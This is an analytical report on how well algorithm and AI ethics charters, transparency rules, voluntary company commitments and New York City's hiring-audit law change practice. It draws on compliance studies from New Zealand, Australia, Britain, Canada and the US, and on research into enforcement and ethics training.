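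Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics office, launched the Algorithm Charter in July 2020. *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, on data.govt.nz, lists six commitments for agencies that sign. Signatories promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, embed a Māori perspective, consult the people affected, manage bias in their data, have algorithms peer reviewed regularly, and keep humans in charge. The last commitment includes a contact point for questions and a way to appeal. Agencies rate their algorithms by the likelihood and severity of unintended harm, and focus on the riskiest.

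New Zealand's algorithm charter came with a promise of a review after a year, by which time 27 agencies had signed. The consultancy Taylor Fry did the review, published as data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). It held 25 interviews, 15 with the 14 agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms and ten with outside experts. It also sent questionnaires to other agencies and read internal policies, but it didn't test any algorithms. The government had excluded outcomes from the review because it thought the charter was too new.

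Almost everyone supported the charter, and most signatories had changed something at least partly because of it. Some had set up ethics committees, hired staff or published lists of their algorithms. A few changes affected what developers built or bought. Some agencies chose a simpler model over a more accurate but complex one so that humans could oversee it properly. Some also asked vendors more questions about how their models worked and how biased they were. Agencies reported that executives paid more attention after signing, which let data teams raise concerns early in a project. A charter can therefore help a developer who already has a concern and needs support to raise it.

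These are agencies' accounts of their own conduct. New Zealand also had several other frameworks for data ethics and privacy, so the reviewers could not always tell whether an agency would have changed anyway. The evidence was strongest for the published lists, most of which the reviewers thought would not exist without the charter. The government's later summary, in Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*, credited the charter with agencies' decision to publish algorithms online but left out the reviewers' qualification that this was true in most cases.

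Some agencies had listed all their algorithms, while others had only begun or had picked a few examples. The charter doesn't define an algorithm, so agencies with hundreds of automated processes struggled to decide which ones counted. Agencies also rated their own risks. Some thought the ratings were too easy to manipulate, and some believed another agency had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm.

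No one was responsible for settling such disagreements. Stats NZ had no formal power to oversee compliance, and the charter has no sanctions. No agency complained that the charter had stifled innovation, but few had yet applied its commitments to a particular algorithm.

One agency that used algorithms extensively declined to sign because it feared it couldn't afford to comply. The reviewers suspected it had overestimated the work involved, and it may also have taken the commitments more seriously than some agencies that signed. A list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which agencies are most careful.

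### What New Zealand did next

The reviewers rated each of their suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease. The government made the most progress on the easier ones.

| Suggestion | Importance | Ease | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group in which agencies share their experience | 5 | 4 | Meetings from 2023 |
| A more detailed tool for assessing risk | 3 | 3 | Toolkit released in December 2023 |
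| A public register of algorithms | 4 | 2 | Central AI register promised by 2027 |
| An oversight body | 4 | 1 | No body with oversight powers |

Nine months after the review, RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (September 2022) reported that the government had no action plan for the findings. Stats NZ published a plan in December 2023, together with the toolkit. According to Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2025), a lack of resources then limited consultation and delayed some of the recommendations.

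An outside consultancy compared the toolkit with 14 other frameworks and praised its strengths. The government recommends that agencies publish a completed impact assessment for higher-risk algorithms. By June 2025, 18 months after the toolkit's release, Stats NZ did not know of any agency that had published one. Agencies may have completed assessments privately, but outsiders have no way to tell.

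The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment is a signatory and one of the agencies Taylor Fry interviewed. In 2025 it began writing its own policy on responsible AI, and staff and a union made almost 90 submissions. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reported that the ministry dropped the policy in March 2026 without telling staff. It wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology.

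That month it also tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting ministers' replies to letters from the public. The drafts included made-up information, and most reviewers accepted the first draft or made only minor edits. Neither decision necessarily broke the charter, since drafting letters is probably not the kind of high-risk use it focuses on. But six years after signing, the ministry did not regard its commitments as a reason to finish its own policy.

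RNZ learned about the missing action plan and the abandoned policy from documents released under the Official Information Act, which gives people a right to request government records. The ministry took more than 100 working days to respond, about five times as long as it should have. The charter gives outsiders no comparable right.

### Five compliance rates for one Australian rule

Australia went further with its own agencies by turning one of its ethics principles into an instruction. Transparency is one of the eight principles it published in 2019. In 2024 the government told most federal agencies to appoint an official accountable for AI and, by February 2025, to publish a statement explaining how they use it. Agencies face no penalty for failing to comply.

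Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall looked at 224 agencies for *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (October 2025). They easily found 29 statements, and a deeper search brought the total to 101, or about 45%. They concluded that the policy appeared not to be working.

Their full study, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, supports a milder conclusion. The figure of 29 was the number of statements whose text their program had extracted from a first automated search. When they changed the program to collect links instead, it found 110, although some belonged to bodies outside the policy's scope. The program had probably missed some statements only because they were PDF files or were inside longer documents. So 29 understates how many statements a patient member of the public could have found, although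 very few had the prominent link that the government recommends.

The 45% figure has a different problem. The policy doesn't apply to defence or intelligence agencies, and it only encourages corporate entities, which are legally separate from the government, to publish statements. The 224 entries included both kinds, along with some that weren't agencies, such as an individual, the Attorney-General.

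Other counts differ. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 entities in November 2025 and found 101 statements. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which runs the policy, announced in March 2026 that all 94 agencies subject to the requirement had complied and another 20 had published voluntarily. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a website that checks the statements daily, showed three agencies that had not yet published.

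| Count | Statements found | Agencies expected to have one | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello y Villarino and colleagues, October 2025 | 101 | 224 | 45% |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 101 | 173 | 58% |
| Weatherall and colleagues, February 2026 | 92 | 122 | 75% |
| ANU Cybernetics, mid-2026 | 112 | 115 | 97% |
| Digital Transformation Agency, March 2026 | 94 | 94 | 100% |

The third row combines two of the researchers' figures. The Digital Transformation Agency gave them a list of 92 agencies it considered bound and compliant, and they identified 30 more that might be bound but had no statement they could find.

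The compliance rate depends mostly on how many bodies are counted as obliged to publish, and the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. Australia has only about a hundred non-corporate federal entities, so the lists of 224 and 173 must include many bodies that had no obligation to publish. Several of the 30 apparent gaps are corporate entities, such as the Reserve Bank and the National Gallery. But the official figures need checking too, because the list behind the agency's earlier claim of full compliance included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014.

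The audit may have led the government to disclose more. In February 2026, Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list of the statements, and the Digital Transformation Agency published one the next month. The agency didn't credit the researchers and may already have been planning the list, but it had sent them its private list of compliant agencies only after they published their first results.

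### Statements that comply and reveal little

Weatherall and colleagues read all 110 statements in their final collection, some of them voluntary. In fourteen, the agency reported that it did not use AI. In another five, the researchers couldn't tell whether it did. The office of the eSafety Commissioner, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions, which could describe current use or a vague plan.

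Agencies must disclose uses in which the public may directly interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. In 19 statements, agencies denied having any such uses by repeating or paraphrasing this wording. The Treasury's version could mean that the public never encounters its AI, that the effects are minor, or that the effects are serious but a person intervenes. The researchers blamed the government's wording for not separating these possibilities. They called the agencies' repetition of it "literal compliance", and it is a form of symbolic compliance that can satisfy an auditor with a checklist.

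Other agencies didn't meet even the literal requirements. Of the agencies that used AI, seven didn't address human oversight at all, and eight didn't state that they had appointed an accountable official. Some promised details after their pilots ended, although the rules don't exempt pilots. The most useful statements described particular systems. For example, IP Australia, which registers trade marks, said that the public directly uses its fully automated tool for checking them.

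Pan and colleagues classified all 2,923 sentences in their 101 statements. Agencies mentioned compliance with rules in every statement, about eight times on average, but defined AI in only 41%. The median statement was 498 words long, about a tenth the length of a typical app's privacy policy, and required college-level reading skills. On its website, ANU Cybernetics traces template language shared between the statements, and it rated one department's statement as having no original wording.

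Agencies that work with vulnerable people nearly always state that a human makes the final decision, but Pan and colleagues found that these agencies rarely explain how reviewers check the AI's output or how often reviewers overrule it. The New Zealand ministry's trial shows why these details matter. The ministry could truthfully have reported that a person reviewed every letter, even though most reviewers changed little or nothing.

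The definition of AI also leaves out many automated systems. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, doesn't count software that follows fixed rules, even though such rules can be derived from data and carry the same biases. Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automated government, simply averaged people's annual income to claim, unlawfully, that they owed money to the welfare system. A similar scheme today would probably not appear in an AI transparency statement.

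The information commissioner reviewed how 23 agencies disclosed automated decisions, and IDM reported the results under the headline *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. From 10 December 2026, a change to the Privacy Act will require many agencies to describe such decisions in their privacy policies, whether or not the software counts as AI.

*Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), the Digital Transformation Agency's central list, makes each publisher responsible for its own content, and nobody in the government vouches for what the statements contain. A revised policy from December 2025 requires agencies to keep a register of their AI uses and assess the impact of those within the policy's scope. The register and assessments are closer to developers' work than the statements are, but agencies don't have to describe them in their statements.

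### Registers in Britain, Canada and the United States

Other governments have asked their agencies for more than a short statement and have had more trouble getting it. Since early 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool. Late that year, the Guardian reported that many departments had failed to list their AI, according to Bello y Villarino and colleagues. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Compliance has since improved slightly, but campaigners have identified high-risk systems still missing from the register.

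Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments. Before using a system that helps make decisions about people, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment score determines which safeguards developers must put in place, including how much peer review the system needs. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used. The government had published assessments for only a small fraction of them. That fraction is not a compliance rate, because many of the tools didn't make decisions about people or were older than the rules.

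In the most systematic American study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford broke two presidential orders and a law into 45 legal requirements and searched for public evidence that the government had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also checked whether up to 220 agencies had met the transparency requirements. Nearly half of the agencies had not published the required inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

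Agencies neglected many of these requirements even though they were legal duties rather than voluntary principles. Agencies may have met some of the requirements that nobody could verify but never published the work. But the inventories were supposed to be public. The White House later issued more detailed instructions, and by the end of 2024 agencies had listed more than 1,700 AI uses, over twice as many as the year before. Some of that growth must reflect agencies using more AI.

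The amount of work a rule requires may explain these differences better than whether the rule is binding. Australia's instruction has no penalties, yet nearly all the agencies it covers eventually complied, whereas American agencies ignored presidential orders. A 500-word statement takes an official a few days, while an inventory requires an agency to find out what every team is using. In New Zealand, agencies likewise made lists of algorithms but published no impact assessments. Five countries are too few to prove this, and Australia's agencies may also have complied because researchers were looking for their statements.

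### Companies and the White House

In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included having outsiders test models before release, reporting models' limitations publicly, and protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it).

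Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned each commitment into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies using what the companies had made public. The average company earned just over half of the available points. OpenAI did best, with 83%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

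The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still protect its models. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but they could still reveal that an outside firm had tested them, and most hadn't done so. The researchers mainly complained that the information companies disclose often doesn't allow anyone to verify whether they kept their promises. The scores therefore reflect both conduct and openness, and a careful but secretive company would score lower than a careless one that publishes a lot.

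The companies did slightly better on a more specific promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries committed to publishing a framework for managing severe risks from their most advanced models before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories. That 60% rate is respectable for a promise without penalties. It may have helped that there was a deadline and that anyone could check whether a framework had been published. But the count doesn't show whether the companies follow their frameworks.

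### Evaluators inside the companies

To check whether a charter changes what developers do, someone has to see what happens inside a company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

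OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators may be able to see whether a company delays a release when a test goes badly, which readers of its website can't. The limits on publication are less worrying than a veto would be, but the public can't judge whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassment. Unlike bank examiners, the evaluators have no legal power and are there because the company invited them. The companies that most need checking are probably the least likely to invite them. The evaluators' job is also limited to assessing the safety of very powerful models, so they are unlikely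 to notice that another company's recruitment software shortlists fewer women.

### What the auditors looked at

Nearly all of these checks stop in the middle of the ladder of evidence, at documented practice.

| Check | What the checkers examined | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's review | Interviews, questionnaires and policies | Documented practice |
| Australian studies | Statements on agencies' websites | Documented practice |
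| Stanford's study of US agencies | Public inventories, plans and other records | Documented practice |
| White House scores | Companies' public disclosures | Documented practice |
| Count of Seoul frameworks | Published frameworks | Documented practice |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside two companies | Observed conduct, within the agreed scope |

If an Australian agency bought the recruitment model, it could publish a statement that it uses AI for "workplace productivity", that a person makes every hiring decision and that an accountable official is in place. Every auditor in the first five rows could accept this statement, and the model would still shortlist 40 men and 30 women. An auditor would catch the gap only by running the model on a set of applicants or collecting its past results. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires this kind of outside check.

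Auditors who ask about the systems themselves tend to get less reassuring answers than those who collect statements. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* describes a 2026 report on New South Wales agencies, which found gaps that reduced confidence that the agencies had adequately tested their AI tools. The report recommended that agencies assess the tools against the state's AI assurance framework by June 2027. A report the year before had recommended a central inventory.

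None of these audits had a comparison group, so they measure compliance, not a charter's effect. New Zealand had agencies that hadn't signed its charter, but most made little use of algorithms and would have been a poor match. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had made the White House commitments, and those companies might have scored just as well without making them.

Some companies were clearly already doing part of what they later promised. OpenAI published a report in March 2023 describing how outside experts had tested GPT-4, and it promised the White House four months later that it would arrange such testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments could have prompted at most nine of the 12 frameworks. Those nine came from the 17 signatories that had no framework at the time. That is still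 a majority, and several of those companies had shown little sign of writing a framework before they were asked. But governments were also preparing laws on advanced AI in the year of the summit, and companies could already see what their competitors' frameworks looked like, so some of the nine might have published one anyway.

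## Does enforcement make the difference?

An Australian agency that ignored the transparency rule risked a critical article, and a New Zealand agency that ignored the algorithm charter risked even less. Perhaps charters have a weak record only because breaking them has such minor consequences. If so, the same principles would change what developers do once breaches were likely to be discovered and to have greater consequences.

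A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose holding back the recruitment model would cost $20,000 in late fees. A $100,000 fine with a 30% chance of detection costs $30,000 on average, so the company should wait. If the chance is 5%, the same fine costs only $5,000 on average, and the fine would have to exceed $400,000 to make waiting worthwhile.

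The company pays the fine, so the programmer has different incentives. Missing a deadline may be more likely to hurt the programmer's career than building a biased model that nobody examines.

### How a penalty could change a decision

Enforcement could work through fear of a sanction, but it can also signal to developers that managers take a policy seriously. Developers at a company with a fairness policy may not know whether their managers mean it until a manager delays a release or disciplines someone for skipping a test. Even a small penalty could be such a signal if colleagues hear about it.

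Enforcement can also reassure people who already follow the rules. A developer who spends a week testing for bias may not bother next time if a colleague skips the test and wins a promotion. ECI's *Accountability* (2024), an international survey of employees, suggests that doubts about enforcement are common. About 67% said their supervisor would hold employees accountable, but 30% agreed that their supervisor would overlook unethical conduct that achieved work goals. Employees also thought managers were less likely than other staff to face consequences.

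If enforcement works mainly through fear, a regulator should concentrate on finding more breaches. If it works mainly as a signal, one well-publicised case might do more than many quiet fines. If it works mainly through fairness, it matters a great deal whether managers face the same penalties as their staff. The enforcement studies in the two meta-analyses can't distinguish between these mechanisms, because they recorded only whether, or how strongly, a company enforced its code.

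### Is the strong correlation causal?

The best-known evidence that enforcement matters is the correlation of 0.479 that Kish-Gephart and colleagues found between enforcing a code and fewer unethical choices. Much of that evidence comes from employees who reported both their company's enforcement and their own conduct, and people who have broken a rule have a motive to say that nobody enforced it.

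Enforcement is also hard to separate from the rest of a company's ethical culture, since the two had a correlation of 0.60 in the same data. A company that punishes misconduct usually also has managers who behave well, and those managers may be what keeps misconduct down.

As a rough calculation, if ethical culture had a correlation of 0.5 with fewer unethical choices (an assumed figure), holding culture constant would cut the correlation for enforcement from 0.479 to about 0.26. To explain all of the enforcement correlation, culture would need a correlation of about 0.80, which is implausibly high for this kind of research. So culture could account for much of the relationship but probably not all of it.

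Holding culture constant may also remove some of enforcement's effect, if enforcement helps to create the culture. *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017) defines ethical culture as employees' understanding of "how we do things around here in relation to ethics", and counts the system of rewards and discipline as part of it. Treviño also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Companies with a lot of misconduct have more occasion to punish it, which could hide an effect of enforcement too.

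Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher decides which participants read that a company punishes misconduct. In the experiments that Schell-Busey pooled, enforcement improved judgements and intentions, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Enforcement probably reduces misconduct, but by less than the 0.479 estimate implies.

The effect of enforcement may also depend on the workplace. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* summarises a 2014 study by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues of 974 employees of for-profit companies. Formal systems, such as ethics training and advice hotlines, were associated with less deception only where employees felt strong informal pressure to break ethical standards. Kaptein's 2011 survey suggests the opposite, since no feature of a code made a detectable difference where managers behaved badly. The studies measured different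 things, and neither tested penalties on their own. But if Tenbrunsel and colleagues are right, formal systems are most useful to people like the recruitment programmer, whose manager wants the model by Friday.

### Which parts of an ethics programme matter?

In 2015, Kaptein published a second survey, of 5,065 employees in the United States, which covered nine components of companies' ethics programmes rather than codes alone. Employees saw less unethical behaviour in organisations that had a programme, and less still where the programme had more components. Kaptein also worked out the best order for adopting the components.

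| Suggested order | Component | Relationship with less unethical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code of ethics | Direct |
| 2 | Training and communication | Direct |
| 3 | Policies that hold staff accountable | Direct, and the strongest |
| 4 | Monitoring and auditing | Direct |
| 5 | Policies for investigating and correcting misconduct | Direct |
| 6 | Ethics office or officer | Indirect |
| 7 | Line for reporting misconduct | Indirect |
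| 8 | Incentives for ethical conduct | Indirect |
| None | Screening before employment | None found |

Code enforcement consists of three of the five components with a direct relationship: accountability, monitoring and investigation. Most government charters provide the first of the five components and some offer the second, but they leave the three enforcement components to companies.

The order is less certain than the relationships because a survey of this kind doesn't follow companies as they add components. The suggested order also closely matches the order in which American organisations usually adopt the components, which may explain some of the result. If only companies with a full programme set up an ethics office, the office has little misconduct left to prevent.

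Kaptein's two surveys also produced conflicting results on codes, which were associated with slightly more misconduct in his full 2011 model but with less in 2015. The finding on accountability is consistent with the earlier work on enforcement, but it too relies on employees' own descriptions of their workplaces.

### New York City's rule for hiring algorithms

New York City offers a test outside the survey data because it turned the principle of fairness into a rule with fines. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. Since 5 July 2023, employers have had to complete a bias audit in the year before using a tool and notify candidates of its use, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with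 Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and the employer must post a summary on its website. The recruitment model picks 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so its "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to raise it. A company that breaks the law can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

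For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits and notices in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers that tended to hire Cornell University graduates. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

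The researchers explain why nobody can know whether the 95% of employers with missing audits broke the law. The rule applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these, and some don't use such tools at all. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit may or may not be a breach.

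The students may also have missed some documents, since the replies turned up two audits they hadn't found. But a longer search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, although some of that software doesn't rank applicants.

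Employers had a good reason not to publish their audits. A rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use an audit showing an impact ratio of 0.75 as evidence against the company, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors told another research team that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios were therefore probably better than the typical tool's.

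Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 0.85 times the men's. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women, of whom the tool selected eight, the true ratio would be 0.70. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that many tools that appeared to pass could fail.

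Enforcement depended on complaints, and in 2024 Wright and colleagues did not know of any. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". When auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in its check of 32 companies' audits, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They blamed this partly on DCWP's failure to follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

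These figures suggest, roughly, how a large fine can become a weak deterrent. If an applicant had called the hotline about a real breach, the call had about a one-in-four chance of reaching DCWP, which then had perhaps a one-in-17 chance of recognising the problem. The maximum fine for a single violation lasting a year is $547,500, but with a combined chance of about 1.5%, the expected fine would be about $8,000. The calculation is crude because DCWP was reviewing posted audits, not following up calls. It also assumes that somebody complains.

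The law also gave employers ways to comply without improving anything. A client of the recruitment company might fall outside the law by giving the model's ranking no more weight than an interview, even if the same model still shortlisted 40 men and 30 women. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade report from the law's first months, Fleischer-Black found that several of one lawyer's clients had put their audits aside after the city's final rules changed a definition. The law did influence some employers, including one that told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

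New York City's Local Law 144 places no duties on the developers of hiring models unless they are also the employer. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the training data or the model's inner workings. A programmer who builds recruitment software would notice the law only if a client in New York asked difficult questions before signing a contract.

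New York may soon provide a better test of enforcement. DCWP promised the comptroller that it would route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If many more employers post audits while the law stays the same, that would be good evidence that detection matters. If few do, employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them is probably the larger problem.

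### Three state laws on the most powerful models

American states have also turned some of AI companies' voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

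New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which start in 2028.

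Companies will find it harder to claim that these laws don't apply to them than New York's employers did, because annual revenue is easier to check than the weight a manager gives to a score. It is also easy to check whether a company has published a framework. Incidents are harder to check, because often only the company knows that something went wrong, and it decides whether the event was serious enough to report. Illinois's audits could help if the auditors see more than the documents a company chooses to show them.

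A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the New York law covers. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to make such a company delay an important release. The embarrassment of a public case, or the use of that case in a later lawsuit, could matter more. South Korea's AI Basic Act has much smaller fines, which the government has put on hold.

There has been little time for enforcement. New York and Illinois can't bring a case under their laws until 2027. *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (Compliance Week, November 2026) reported that New York's attorney general had set up a unit to protect residents' safety and privacy from AI harms. The unit is in place before the state's frontier law takes effect, but the fines on hiring tools show that someone also has to use the powers well. None of the three laws would help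 the recruitment programmer, whose company is far too small for them to cover.

### What sanctions can spoil

Sanctions can also make conduct worse, or make it look better than it is. The United States has long rewarded companies for the appearance of enforcement. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have offered lighter penalties to companies whose staff commit crimes, if the companies have effective programmes to prevent and detect those crimes. Most large companies set one up, but Treviño and colleagues report that many regulators fear too many are "check-the-box" programmes, which look good on paper while employees regard them as window dressing.

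This is symbolic compliance, and enforcement can encourage it when the enforcer checks for documents. In 2004 the government revised the guidelines to require a culture that encourages ethical conduct, but culture is harder to inspect than a training schedule. Treviño and colleagues recommend anonymous employee surveys, but warn that companies and staff will have reason to alter their answers if regulators can see the raw responses. They suggest that an independent body hold the data.

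Companies can also waive their own rules. Schell-Busey recounts that before the energy company Enron collapsed, its directors waived parts of its code of ethics so that the chief financial officer could benefit from transactions involving the company. Since 2002, American public companies have had to disclose such waivers for senior managers. Internal penalties are weakest against the people who decide when to apply them, which is one reason to want an outside enforcer.

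Another objection is that people who did something because it was right may begin to treat it as a transaction once there is a penalty for not doing it. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently saw the fine as payment for a service.

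Something similar could happen to developers. A programmer who now worries that the recruitment model may be unfair could learn to worry only about the 0.8 threshold, and would release a model with a ratio of 0.81 without further concern. But parents collecting children differ greatly from companies facing a regulator, and a larger fine might have worked.

An experiment at a European multinational in 2015 found little sign of crowding out. Researchers randomly gave 1,005 managers one of ten versions of a code of conduct, or no code, and then asked what they would do in four dilemmas, such as whether to accept a luxury trip. On a scale from 4 to 24, where higher scores meant less ethical intentions, managers without a code averaged 7.6. Those whose code opened with a message about prohibitions and sanctions averaged 6.6, and those whose code opened with a message about guidance and values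 averaged 6.5. Only the values group differed significantly from the group without a code, but the two messages led to almost identical averages, so emphasizing sanctions had no visible harm or added benefit. The experiment measured only stated intentions, and the company in the scenarios was fictional.

The clearest harm in New York was a different one, an incentive for employers not to audit their tools. An audit may produce evidence against the employer, so a sensible lawyer might advise against it. Wright and colleagues call this risk deliberate ignorance. A government could reduce it by protecting companies that find and fix a problem, or by making the penalty for not auditing larger than the risk of auditing.

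### Persuasion first, with sanctions in reserve

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid combines trusting companies with punishing them. At the wide base, a regulator handles most cases by advising, explaining and asking for improvement. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, and eventually criminal charges or the loss of a licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

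The pyramid allows for different kinds of people. Persuasion suits those who want to do the right thing, fines suit those who weigh whether breaking the rules is worthwhile, and the sanctions at the top are for those whom neither can stop. Because a regulator rarely knows in advance which kind it is facing, it starts with persuasion to avoid insulting well-meaning companies, and the threat of sanctions gives the others a reason to listen. Braithwaite argues that regulators who can punish severely will seldom need to. Schell-Busey used the pyramid as the basis for her proposal on corporate codes, in which companies regulate themselves mainly through persuasion and keep sanctions for cases that need a stronger deterrent.

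On this view, a government charter is a reasonable base for the pyramid but lacks the higher levels. An Australian regulator using the pyramid on the recruitment company might first send it the fairness principle and ask for its selection rates. If the company refused, or shipped the model without investigating the gap, the regulator could order an independent test and then turn to Australia's anti-discrimination laws. Most of the work would still be conversation, but the programmer could tell a manager that someone may ask for the selection rates.

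The evidence doesn't show that this works better than a simple rule with a fine, because studies of codes compare companies that enforce with companies that don't, and rarely compare the order in which companies use their enforcement tools. It also depends on the regulator noticing when persuasion has failed. DCWP accepted 31 of 32 audits, and a regulator that made the same mistake at the base of the pyramid would have no reason to escalate.

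## Does ethics training change developers' work?

A fine can't deter a programmer who doesn't realise that shortlisting 40 men and 30 women might be unfair, but a course could teach them to check. Kaptein also suggests training as the second step in building an ethics programme, after the code itself. Researchers have evaluated ethics courses for decades, mostly with business and science students, though a few have studied people who build software.

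### What ethics courses improve

An early meta-analysis by Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, pooled 25 business ethics programmes and found that they had a "minimal impact" on people's ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. Later meta-analyses were more favourable. Gulseren and Turner (2019) compared six meta-analyses in *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions*, written for a leadership centre at the University of Calgary. The largest one on business ethics, by Medeiros and colleagues (2017), covered 83 studies. It found an effect of d = 0.46 on what it called behavioural outcomes, which means the average person who took the training outscored about 68% of those who didn't. The effect on attitudes was d = 0.16, which means the average person who took the training outscored about 56%.

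The word "behavioural" is misleading because the category combined moral reasoning and ethical decision-making with conduct, and the largest gains were in decision-making. A student who writes a better answer to a case study raises the behavioural figure even if they would act no differently at work. In the sciences, a meta-analysis of 150 studies found the largest gains in knowledge and in how ethical the trainees thought they were, but thinking oneself more ethical doesn't show better conduct.

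The six meta-analyses are also not fully independent, because five share two authors, Michael Mumford and Shane Connelly, and the newer ones include studies from the older ones. The rise from "minimal" to moderate effects comes partly from analyzing outcomes separately, since the effect on attitudes is still small.

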